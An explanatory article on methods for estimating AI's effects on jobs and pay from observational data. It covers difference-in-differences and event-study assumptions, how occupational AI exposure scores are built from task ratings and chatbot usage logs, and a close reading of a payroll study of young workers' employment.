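# Identifying AI's effects on work and society from observational data

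## What it takes to say that AI caused a change

Economists study AI's effects on jobs and pay mostly with observational data, meaning records of employment, earnings and hiring in which AI use was not randomly assigned. This research grew quickly after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text or computer code. Estimates of how such systems, known as generative AI, affect workers differ widely. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used the payroll records of millions of American workers. It reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The paper presents this figure as descriptive rather than causal. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish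 government records and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out all but small effects.

Most experiments with AI measure something narrower than its effect on jobs, such as productivity. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed these experiments in *AI and jobs* and put the productivity gains at roughly 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. A worker who finishes a task sooner may lose the job, keep it or gain colleagues, depending partly on how much more customers buy once the work gets cheaper. A trial that lasts an afternoon is too short to show which of these will happen.

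According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces the participation that now gives them that influence. Ordinary people get part of their bargaining power from employers' and governments' need for their labour, so a slow loss of influence would first have to show up in data like these, as a gradual change in hiring, pay or who makes decisions inside firms. Recessions and interest rates affect the same data, so a method that cannot separate their effects from AI's could miss the change or report one that did not happen.

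### The counterfactual

Saying that AI caused a change means comparing what happened to a group of workers or firms with what would have happened to them over the same months without AI. Economists call this second outcome the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because the same software developer cannot live through 2023 both with and without ChatGPT. Researchers have to estimate it, and their methods differ mainly in how they do so.

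A before-and-after comparison gives AI's causal effect only if the outcome would have stayed the same without AI, as Baker, Callaway and colleagues explain in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2025), a guide for practitioners. That condition plainly fails here, so a fall in employment after ChatGPT's launch does not by itself prove that AI caused it. A review from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, lists several other possible causes. Some occupations over-hired during the pandemic, and occupations also differ in how well they suit remote work, how much tariffs affect them and how far they rely on immigrant workers. Job postings in occupations exposed to AI had begun to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Asking managers does not help much either, because an executive who hired too many people in 2021 has good reason to present the layoffs as a success of AI.

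Employment growth in jobs exposed to AI doesn't show that AI created jobs, either. In the payroll sample of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%.

Comparing two groups at a single moment can mistake an existing difference between them for an effect. Sant'Anna (2026), in *ECON 730*, a lecture course at Emory University, gives the example of an invented training programme that attracts low-paid workers. Their average wage rises from 19 to 25.5, while that of untrained workers rises from 29 to 31. After the programme the trained workers still earn 5.5 less, which makes the training look harmful. Their own gain of 6.5 overstates the benefit, because wages were rising for everyone. Subtracting the 2 that the untrained workers gained gives the true effect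 in the example, 4.5.

### A worked difference-in-differences

That subtraction is called a difference-in-differences. It takes the change over time in an affected group and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group. Here is an example with invented employment figures from before and after AI arrived.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 200 | 194 | −3% |
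| Comparison jobs | 100 | 104 | +4% |

The estimate is −3 minus 4, or −7 percentage points. It assumes that without AI, exposed jobs would also have grown by 4%, to 208. Actual employment is 14 jobs short of that, or 6.7%. The American figure is calculated the same way. Employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. If both groups start at 100, they end at about 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% below 110.

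The shortfall of 14 jobs assumes that without AI both groups would have grown by the same percentage. If they would instead have gained the same number of jobs, four each, the counterfactual is 204 and the shortfall is 10. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, point out that if two groups would have moved in parallel in levels, they will generally not have done so in logarithms, and vice versa. Percentages seem the more natural choice for occupations of very different size, but the four numbers in the table can't show which assumption is right.

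Researchers usually obtain the estimate from a regression, here with the logarithm of employment as the outcome:

log(jobs) = α + γ·Exposed + λ·After + β·(Exposed × After) + ε

*Exposed* equals 1 for the exposed group and 0 for the comparison group, and *After* equals 1 in the later period and 0 in the earlier one. The constant α is the starting level of the comparison group, the logarithm of 100. The group effect γ captures all fixed differences between the groups, such as exposed jobs being twice as numerous at the start (0.693, the logarithm of 2). The period effect λ captures changes common to both groups, such as a general upswing (0.039, or 4%). The interaction β is the change in exposed jobs beyond the shift common to both groups. It is −0.070, which corresponds to the shortfall of 6.7%. The error term ε is the remaining variation, which is zero with only four numbers but matters in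 real data with many occupations, firms and months.

β cannbe attributed to AI from the equation alone, because it also includes the effect of any other cause that began at the same time and affected only exposed jobs. Sant'Anna therefore treats the regression as a way to compute an estimate, which can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions from outside the regression.

Even when those assumptions hold, β is an average effect on the group that AI reached, and its value can depend on how that average is weighted. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 0.1 relative to the comparison counties when every county had equal weight, but fell by 2.6 when counties were weighted by population. Neither figure is statistically significant. Researchers studying AI likewise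 have to choose whether to estimate its effect on the average occupation or on the average worker.

### Three assumptions, and how AI could break them

The **parallel trends** assumption is that, without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups may start at different levels, and may differ for reasons connected with AI, as long as those differences do not affect their trends. But the occupations exposed to generative AI are not a random sample. Many are office and software jobs, and if these had grown unusually fast during the pandemic and were due to shrink again, employment in exposed occupations would have fallen behind with or without chatbots.

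Researchers who assume **no anticipation** mean that nobody changes their behaviour on learning of a planned treatment, argue Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*. Taken literally, the term means only that a future treatment cannot affect the past, which is trivially true. People clearly might change their behaviour in anticipation of AI. A firm that expects software to handle its customer enquiries next year may leave vacancies unfilled this year. In a survey reported in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), American workers on average put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, and someone with that fear may switch occupation early. If such reactions had already cut exposed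 jobs in the example from 202 to 200 before the official start, the true effect would be about minus 8 points and the estimate would be too small. Where an announcement alone changes behaviour, Baker and colleagues would date the treatment from the announcement. AI arrives in many releases, so it is hard to say which announcement to use.

**No spillovers.** AI must not affect the comparison group. This condition can fail because people who lose exposed jobs look for others. Koca, who models the effect of language models on wages and employment, notes that workers with no direct exposure can face more competition as others move into their occupations. Suppose that two of the four new comparison jobs in the example exist only because displaced workers took them. Without AI, comparison employment would have grown by 2%, so the true effect on exposed jobs is minus 5 points. The estimate of minus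 7 counts the displaced workers twice, as a loss in exposed jobs and as a gain in comparison jobs. The error can run the opposite way if AI also reduces hiring in the comparison jobs.

### The event study

With many periods of data, a researcher can run an event study, which estimates a separate β for each month or quarter before and after the start date. By convention, as Sun and Shapiro note in *Linear Panel Event Studies*, researchers set the coefficient for the last period before the start to zero, so each of the others measures how much the gap between the groups differs from the gap in that period. If the groups were already drifting apart before the start date, the earlier coefficients show this pre-trend.

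Similar trends in two groups before AI's arrival are reassuring, but they don't guarantee that the trends would have stayed similar without it. Roth and colleagues repeat the example of boys and girls, who grow at the same pace until about 13 and then diverge, though nobody should conclude that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. A pre-trend test can also have too little statistical power to detect an existing difference in trends. Suppose AI has no effect and the two groups drift apart at a steady rate. In a simple design with one period on either side and equally precise estimates, a drift that the test detects only half the time will also produce a false "effect" half the time, which is ten times the 5% error rate expected with a 95% confidence interval.

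Roth and colleagues recommend that researchers report how large a violation of parallel trends would overturn the result. If the widest departure before the start was 2 points, the later departure would have to be three and a half times as large to account for the whole invented effect of minus 7 (leaving sampling error aside). A departure that large is more plausible when other things are changing, as they were during the pandemic rebound and the sharp rise in interest rates that followed.

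A visible pre-trend is also ambiguous. The groups may never have been comparable, or firms may already have been reacting to AI, and Sun and Shapiro warn that researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from the plot. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which the researcher states how much anticipation is believable and then works out what violation of parallel trends the rest of the pre-trend implies.

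### Three designs

The most common design compares occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones, using a score for how much of each occupation's work AI could do. It doesn't require data on who uses AI, so it works on any dataset with job titles and dates. But the scores measure only what is feasible, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize them for leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether and how fast employers adopt AI. Any other shock that affects desk work and manual work differently will also look like an effect of AI.

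Comparing firms or workers that adopt AI with those that do not comes closer to measuring actual use, but adopters choose to adopt and may already differ from the rest. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of an AI coding assistant, found that the firms that eventually adopted it were already growing faster before it launched, so a simple comparison would have mixed that growth with any effect of the tool. This problem may partly explain why results conflict. In *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) contrasts an American study that found less junior employment at adopting firms, along with some differences that predated adoption, with the Danish finding of no gap in entry-level hiring. He leaves open whether the results differ because of the two countries' institutions, how each study measured adoption, or the statistics.

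The third possibility is an outside event that changes AI use for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* uses procurement cycles that firms had fixed beforehand, so that part of the difference in when firms adopt comes from the purchasing calendar and not from their growth. Such a design can be the most convincing, provided that the event affects employment only through AI. But its results often apply only to the firms studied. According to the same study, applicants whom large adopters turn away may find work at smaller employers, so a fall in hiring at the large firms need not mean fewer jobs overall. The ideal would be a true experiment. Chandar would like to see one in which an AI company gives randomly chosen firms a discount on subscriptions and researchers then follow them for months, if not years.

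### What the data record and what they lack

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the difficulty is finding data that are timely, detailed about individual workers and verifiable from administrative records. Most sources meet only one or two of these requirements.

Household surveys such as the American Current Population Survey interview people every month, whether or not they have jobs, and aim to represent the whole country. But they have few respondents in narrow groups such as customer-service workers under 26, and even the much larger American Community Survey has wide margins of error for these groups.

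Payroll files avoid the problem of small samples. ADP, which supplied the American records, runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million employees, and the research sample follows between 3.5 and 5 million of them each month. But ADP's clients are not a random set of employers, and the sample contains too many large firms and manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. It keeps only firms present throughout the period, so it leaves out those that opened or closed. About 30% of the records also lack a job title, which the researchers filled in where they could. The gap between exposed and unexposed young workers is wider in this sample than in the national surveys, which is a reason for some caution about how large the gap is.

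National registers, such as Denmark's, are built from state administrative records, so they largely avoid the bias that can arise when a dataset covers only one company's clients. Researchers usually get them after a delay, and each register covers a single country, whose labour institutions may weaken or strengthen AI's effects.

Job postings are available almost immediately and show what employers say they want. But not every posting leads to a hire, and generative AI has made postings a less reliable measure of demand by making them easier to write. Employers may now post more jobs that they have little intention of filling. Online professional profiles let researchers follow careers from firm to firm, but people write these profiles themselves, update them when it suits them, and in many occupations never create one.

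These sources generally don't record whether a given worker uses AI. Researchers have to get that information elsewhere, and much of the disagreement between studies starts with how they do it.

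## Measuring exposure to AI and use of AI

Because records of AI use are missing, most researchers give each occupation an AI exposure score and apply it to everyone with that job title. Others measure adoption directly, with surveys, job advertisements or payment records.

### Rating the tasks in a job

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. Its version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). One task of an acute care nurse, for example, is to set up and monitor ventilators and catheters. People or an AI model rate how much AI could speed up each task, and researchers average the ratings for each occupation.

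The most widely used ratings come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four authors had posts at OpenAI. Their raters put each task into one of three classes:

- **E0:** a language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality of the result.
- **E1:** a person with ChatGPT could do the task in half the time or less, at the same quality.
- **E2:** the model alone would not halve the time, but additional software built on top of it could.

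The beta score of an occupation (the name is unrelated to the regression coefficient β) is a weighted average over its tasks:

beta score = Σᵢ wᵢ × (E1ᵢ + 0.5 × E2ᵢ)

E1ᵢ equals 1 if task i belongs to class E1 and 0 otherwise, and E2ᵢ is defined the same way for class E2. The weights wᵢ sum to one, and tasks that O\*NET lists as core to the occupation get twice the weight of supplementary tasks. Class E2 counts for half because someone still has to invest in the software.

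Suppose an occupation has two core tasks, one rated E1 and one E2, and two supplementary tasks, one rated E1 and one E0. Each core task has a weight of one third and each supplementary task one sixth. The beta score counts E2 tasks at half weight, so it is 0.33 + 0.17 + 0.17 + 0, or 0.67. The score would be 0.50 if E2 tasks counted for nothing and 0.83 if they counted in full. The weight given to E2 matters about as much in the real data, where the average score from human ratings is 0.14 without E2, 0.30 with half weight and 0.46 with full weight.

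Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks together with contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models but mostly didn't work in the occupations concerned. These human raters often rated a general activity without knowing which job it belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier, who handles money in person, and an online merchant, who emails a confirmation. GPT-4 rated the tasks too, and for the beta score it agreed with the humans 65.6% of the time. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if jobs can't really be broken down into tasks, their analysis is largely invalid. Their definition of exposure covers both AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, so a high score doesn't predict whether employment will rise or fall.

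Researchers usually rank occupations by exposure score and divide them into fifths, which can employ very different numbers of workers. In the payroll sample behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the most exposed fifth of occupations employed 38.3% of workers in November 2022 and the least exposed fifth only 6.4%. Comparisons between these two fifths therefore depend on a rather small group of workers in the least exposed occupations.

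Exposure ratings also depend on which model produces them. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models apply the same rubric to identical tasks. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. When they used the scores in a county-level difference-in-differences analysis, the estimate was significantly negative with one model's ratings and positive but insignificant with another's. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on whether GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4.5 did the rating. Some of that spread may reflect real progress, if newer models judge tasks by what newer models can do. In that case the scores describe different years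 and aren't interchangeable.

### Rating abilities instead

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, start from the abilities that a job requires. O\*NET describes occupations by 52 of these, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Felten and colleagues used crowd-sourced survey answers on how closely each ability relates to ten applications of AI, among them translation, image recognition and strategy games. Adding up the ten answers gives the exposure Aⱼ of ability j. The score of an occupation is then

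score = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼ × Iⱼ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼ × Iⱼ)

where Lⱼ is how prevalent the ability is in that occupation and Iⱼ how important it is.

To adapt the score to chatbots, they kept language modelling and set the other nine applications to zero. Telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors at the top of the list, but the old and new scores correlated at 0.979. Dropping applications such as image recognition and video games made so little difference that the score probably does little more than separate jobs that depend on thinking and talking from jobs that depend on the body.

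### Scores from usage logs

AI companies can see what people ask their systems to do. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to match each of one million conversations to the closest O\*NET task, and then grouped the tasks by occupation. They left out business customers, but Anthropic's later releases added queries sent through its programming interface (API), which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

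These figures describe tasks, and the users may have other jobs. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) classifies a conversation about debugging software under computer and mathematical occupations, so a biologist who fixes a script adds to the measured exposure of programmers. Consumer and API queries also involve different kinds of work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) draws on 1.9 million queries from one week in August 2025 and counts a query as automation when the user hands the task largely or entirely to Claude. About 40% of consumer queries met this definition, compared with 70% of API queries.

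Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, combine ratings with usage data. They identify which of the tasks that a language model could theoretically speed up show automated use, then average over each occupation, weighting tasks by their estimated share of working time. Usage tends to occur where the raters expected it, since tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as infeasible account for only 3% of observed Claude use. But the combined score includes those ratings, so the two measures are not independent, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out. Similar results from both are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

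Microsoft researchers built their score differently. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 American conversations with the chatbot Bing Copilot from January to September 2024 and matched them to 332 work activities that recur across occupations. The score of occupation i is

aᵢ = Σⱼ 1[fⱼ ≥ 0.0005] × cⱼ × sⱼ × wᵢⱼ

The first term equals 1 if activity j makes up at least 0.05% of use, and 0 otherwise. An activity that makes up 5% of use therefore counts no more than one that makes up 0.05%, which limits the influence of a few very common uses. The other terms are the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task (cⱼ), the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity (sⱼ), and the importance of the activity to the occupation (wᵢⱼ). The final score averages one score for what users wanted and one for what Copilot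 did. It has a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

### How much the choice of usage data matters

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested whether it matters whose logs a score comes from. They first measured how far each occupation is over-represented on a platform, using the ratio

ψ = share of the platform's conversations / share of US employment

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 3.4% of jobs, so ψ, the ratio of the two shares, is about 9. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs, so its ψ is about 0.08. In API use, ψ for computer and mathematical occupations rises to about 15.

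For each occupation and platform, their measurement-error equation is

platform score = ψ × E + η + u

E is the occupation's true exposure, defined as the share of its tasks for which AI could replace or assist a worker at comparable quality. The term η arises when people use the chatbot for a different mix of tasks than they do at work. For example, a lawyer might use it for drafting but never for court appearances. The last term, u, is random noise. Suppose that true exposure is 0.6 for computer jobs and 0.2 for food preparation, a ratio of three to one. Ignoring η and u, the platform scores are 0.6 × 9.4 = 5.64 and 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016, a ratio of about 350 to one.

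Collecting more conversations doesn't remove this error. Random noise in a score pulls a regression coefficient towards zero, and noisier scores pull it further, but here the error is larger in occupations where exposure is high. If a platform multiplies every difference in exposure by some factor, the coefficient is divided by that factor, so doubling the differences halves the coefficient. Yin and Ogut put each score on a common scale before running the regression, which cancels this uniform stretching. Any differences between their results must therefore come from how the scores rank and space the occupations, or from which occupations they cover.

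The regression is a difference-in-differences on 13.1 million yearly observations of workers in the American Community Survey from 2015 to 2024. It compares employment in 2023 and 2024 with earlier years. Each of the ten runs uses a different exposure measure and is otherwise identical. The table gives the difference in employment, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more exposure.

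| Exposure measure | Unadjusted | Reweighted to the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer, December 2024 | −0.116 | |
| Claude consumer, August 2025 | −0.163 | |
| Claude consumer, February 2026 | −0.222 | |
| Claude API, August 2025 | −0.144 | |
| Claude API, February 2026 | −0.152 | |
| Anthropic's combined score | −0.139 | −0.010 |
| Combined score with February 2026 usage | −0.155 | |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.191 | −0.110 |

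The largest unadjusted coefficient is 1.9 times the smallest, and including the two reweighted versions would make the range far wider. The scoring method also changes with the platform, because the Claude rows use plain conversation shares while the combined score also includes the task ratings. The first Claude release gives about half the decline that the February 2026 release does. But when Yin and Ogut put the successive consumer and API releases into the combined score, the estimate shrank from −0.113 to −0.083. Whether the estimate grows or shrinks over time therefore depends on how the researcher turns conversations into a score.

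In a separate comparison, they applied the combined recipe to either consumer or API conversations from the same months. The consumer estimates were −0.087, −0.098 and −0.076, and the API estimates were +0.015, +0.041 and +0.055. Yin and Ogut attribute the change of sign to the different user bases. But none of the three API estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the plain API shares in the table give clearly negative estimates. Under their own equation, the sign could flip only if a score were negatively related to true exposure, which is hard to believe for a channel where computer work makes up half the traffic. It is safer to conclude that the consumer data show a small relative decline and that the API data, under that recipe, show none.

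None of these coefficients is a reliable estimate of AI's effect on employment. Six of the ten measures fail the pre-trends test, and Yin and Ogut use the regression only to diagnose the scores.

To correct this, they divide each score by ψ, so that every occupation counts according to its share of the workforce. This shrinks the estimate for the combined score by 93%, to almost nothing, and the one for Copilot by 42%. In Massenkoff and McCrory's published regression of official job growth projections for 2024 to 2034 on exposure, the decline per standard deviation of exposure falls from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points. The most exposed occupations include statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries before the adjustment, and customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers after it.

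Whether dividing by ψ is right depends on what the score should measure. In a worker survey from late 2024, 48% of people in computer and mathematical jobs had used generative AI at work in the past month, against 12% in personal services, a group that includes food preparation. That is a fourfold difference, while their ψ values differ by a factor of more than 100. The logs therefore exaggerate a real gap, partly because heavy users hold many conversations. Dividing by ψ is right for a researcher studying what AI could do, but it also discards information about where people use AI. The 42% for Copilot is even harder to interpret, because the threshold in Microsoft's formula means that its score never rose in proportion to conversations.

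### What counts as using AI

Worker surveys count people who say they use AI and, unlike usage logs, also reach people who don't. The figures of 48% and 12% come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run online. It isn't a probability sample, and Yin and Ogut could get detailed figures from it for only 270 occupations. Someone who asked a chatbot one question in a month also counts as a user in those figures, just like someone who works with it all day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which collects several such surveys, reports that use has generally risen but that some recent workplace surveys show a fall.

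Surveys and logs also give different results on what people use AI for. Bick and colleagues found that a classifier had assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to the task of editing written materials, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list it. The top 5% of tasks made up 57% of use in the chat data and 19% in their survey. People edit text in nearly every office job, but a classifier that has to pick one task from the list will assign all of that editing to the same few occupations.

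Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that datasets on firms' AI can lead to different conclusions because they capture different things, such as inventing AI or using it, and building it in-house or buying it. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey regularly asks a large sample of American firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 the question was about use in producing goods or services, and the bureau then reworded it to cover any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only for its bookkeeping could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The reported share of firms using AI jumped from roughly one in ten to nearly one in five, mostly because of the new wording. A researcher who joined the two series would see a surge of adoption in late 2025 and might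 look for its effects on hiring in the following months.

Researchers can use job advertisements to measure AI adoption, counting a firm as an adopter when it tries to hire people with AI skills. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) used this method to study American employers before chatbots became common. The method made sense when using AI usually meant employing specialists to build it, but it now misses much of firms' AI use. For example, a law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for all its staff may never advertise an AI job.

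Spending records identify AI use from payments. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, counts a business as an adopter when it pays for an AI product. Payments have exact dates, which helps in event studies, and the records don't rely on anyone's memory or interpretation. But they miss free accounts, subscriptions that employees pay for themselves and AI features that come with software the firm already had. They also cover only the card company's customers.

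### Choosing a measure

A researcher should first decide whether the question is about what AI could do, what people do with it, or which workers and firms have adopted it.

| Question | Main measure | Alternatives to report |
|---|---|---|
| Did occupations that AI could affect change more than others? | Task ratings, with one version for all years | Ratings by people and by several models; an ability-based score |
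| In which tasks are people handing work to AI? | Usage logs, with automation separate from assistance | A second platform; consumer and business use separately; a version reweighted to the workforce |
| Do workers who use AI fare differently? | A worker survey linked to employment records | Daily use as well as any use |
| Do firms that adopt AI change their hiring? | A firm survey or dated payments | A second definition of adoption, such as job postings |
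| How fast is adoption spreading? | One survey question with constant wording | Separate series before and after any change of wording |

The researcher should then rerun the whole analysis with each alternative, because two scores can be highly correlated and still rank many occupations differently. Two releases of the Claude data fourteen months apart had a rank correlation of 0.85, yet 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. The write-up should give the version and date of each score, since Anthropic changes its methods between releases. For example, Anthropic (2026) introduced a new classifier and a higher sampling rate in its June report. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Yin and her co-authors recommend using results from several models when a language model did the rating. A study that tries ten measures should publish all ten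 estimates, since readers otherwise can't know whether the researchers picked the one that happened to be significant.

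## Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations in payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied an exposure score to employment records on a larger scale than most studies. The records don't show which employers use AI, and ADP, the payroll company that supplied them, made the firms anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match them to job advertisements or other signs of adoption. They compare occupations instead, so their result depends on how well the score sorts occupations and on what else affected those occupations after November 2022.

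### Building the sample

The main sample covers full-time workers under 70 at firms with payroll records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Using this balanced panel avoids mistaking a firm joining or leaving ADP for hiring or layoffs. A smaller panel of firms with records since January 2018 covers more of the years before ChatGPT.

ADP's own researchers assign more than 7,000 standardised job titles to official occupation codes. Where a worker's title is missing, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the worker's most recent code or, failing that, the next one, and drop anyone who still has none. Under this rule, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 12% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. It was 8% lower when they dropped every record without a code, and 7% lower when they copied codes only forwards in time. The decline may be larger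 under their chosen rule because copying codes backwards can add workers to November 2022 but not to June 2026, the last month, which has no later records to copy from. If missing titles are more common among young people in exposed jobs, this would exaggerate the decline somewhat.

The researchers sort occupations into fifths by exposure, using the beta score of Eloundou and colleagues with GPT-4's ratings. Warehouse labourers and housekeeping cleaners are among the largest occupations in the least exposed fifth. The middle fifth includes nurses and truck drivers, and the most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers. Chief executives are the largest occupation in the most exposed fifth, which is implausible for ordinary payrolls and suggests errors in converting job titles to occupation codes. Few chief executives are under 26, so this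 error probably matters little for the main result.

### Where the 19% comes from

The headline figure compares 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, whose employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, with those in the other three fifths, whose employment grew by about 10%. These growth rates differ by 21 percentage points. The 19% shortfall is the same gap as a percentage of the employment level the exposed group would have reached if it had grown at the same rate as the other group.

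The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57% of the age group's workers at the start. Their decline therefore reduced the group's total employment by about 6 points (0.57 × 11), and growth in the other occupations added about 4 (0.43 × 10). The total fell by 1.9%, while employment grew in every older age group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a regression across about 600 occupations, weighted by size, to compare employment growth in each fifth of AI exposure with growth in the least exposed fifth. For the youngest workers at firms present in the data since 2018, employment grew 3.9 points faster in the second fifth and 1.3 points slower in the third, and neither difference is statistically significant. It grew 14.5 points slower in the fourth fifth and 17.9 points slower in the most exposed fifth. The gap therefore opens between the third and fourth fifths, which is also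 where the headline grouping divides occupations.

*AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar 2026), a set of slides on the same payroll data, also reports 19%, but that figure compares only the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth, up to April 2026. Anyone quoting "19%" from this research should check which comparison it refers to.

The pattern does not depend much on the exposure score, as employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13% with each of five alternative measures. The fall varied by region, at about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. Among states grouped by Claude use relative to the size of the labour force, it was steepest, at about 19%, in the group with the heaviest use. That would fit an effect of AI, although these states probably differ in many other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

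### Why total employment hardly moved

The same records show no widespread loss of jobs. Both findings can be true because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample. If 57% of them are in exposed occupations and those occupations are 21 points behind, the missing jobs amount to at most about 1.2% of total employment, which is easy to miss in aggregate figures over three and a half years.

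Household survey data don't show unemployment rising faster in exposed occupations overall, either. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, sorts workers by the ability-based exposure scores of Felten and colleagues. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 in the least exposed.

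### Older workers as a check

If demand for software had slumped for reasons unrelated to AI, firms would need fewer developers of every age, including experienced ones. Comparing age groups within an occupation therefore tests for causes that affect the whole occupation.

In the regression on firms present since 2018, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is −17.9 points for workers aged 22 to 25, −4.8 for those aged 26 to 30 and +0.1 for those aged 35 to 40. Subtracting the figure for the oldest group from the figure for the youngest gives −18.0 points. This triple difference compares the change over time between exposed and unexposed occupations, and then between young and older workers, which removes anything that affected both age groups equally.

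The check is weaker against causes that mostly affect the young, such as a general hiring freeze. Almost everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was under 22 in November 2022, so firms had to refill nearly the whole group by hiring, whereas much of an older group stays in place when hiring stops. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that young people in exposed jobs may depend on hiring more than other young people, because more of those jobs require a degree and graduates start work later. However, they find a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

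AI might also help older workers. If chatbots make senior accountants more valuable to their firms, for example, AI raises older workers' employment in exposed jobs, and the triple difference adds that gain to the loss among the young. The estimate would then measure how far AI shifts demand between age groups rather than how many jobs young people lost.

### Hiring, tasks and pay

Employment can shrink because more people leave or because fewer join. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from one. The hiring and separation rates are the twelve-month totals divided by the group's size a year earlier. Among young workers, separation rates fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, while the hiring rates of the two groups diverged.

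A group of workers can shrink even when fewer people leave than usual. For example, if a group of 100 young workers usually gains and loses 45 people a year, but one year gains 35 and loses 40, it ends that year with 95. Layoff statistics would miss this decline, and it would be hard to identify anyone who lost a job because of it. Hiring and departures also affect each other, since a firm whose staff stay longer has fewer posts to fill.

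Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Claude usage data to test whether the type of AI use matters. Anthropic's classification separates automation from what they call complementary use, in which the user works on a task with Claude, learns from it or has it check finished work. For each age group, they regress employment growth on both measures and total usage together. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was 9.8 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The difference is 3.6 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use has no significant association with young workers' employment and a small positive one (2.4 points) for ages 41 to 49. Later releases of the usage data give similar results for automation.

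Interest rates or remote work would not obviously explain this combination, so it is some of the study's better evidence on how AI might be involved. But the usage data date from 2025 and 2026, after much of the decline. Firms that were short of junior staff for another reason may have turned to Claude to fill the gap, in which case lower employment would have led to AI use.

AI may replace codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. A language model scored each of ADP's job titles from 1 to 10 on both. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The slower entry-level growth is no longer significant once the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation,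 so it may reflect something else about graduate jobs.

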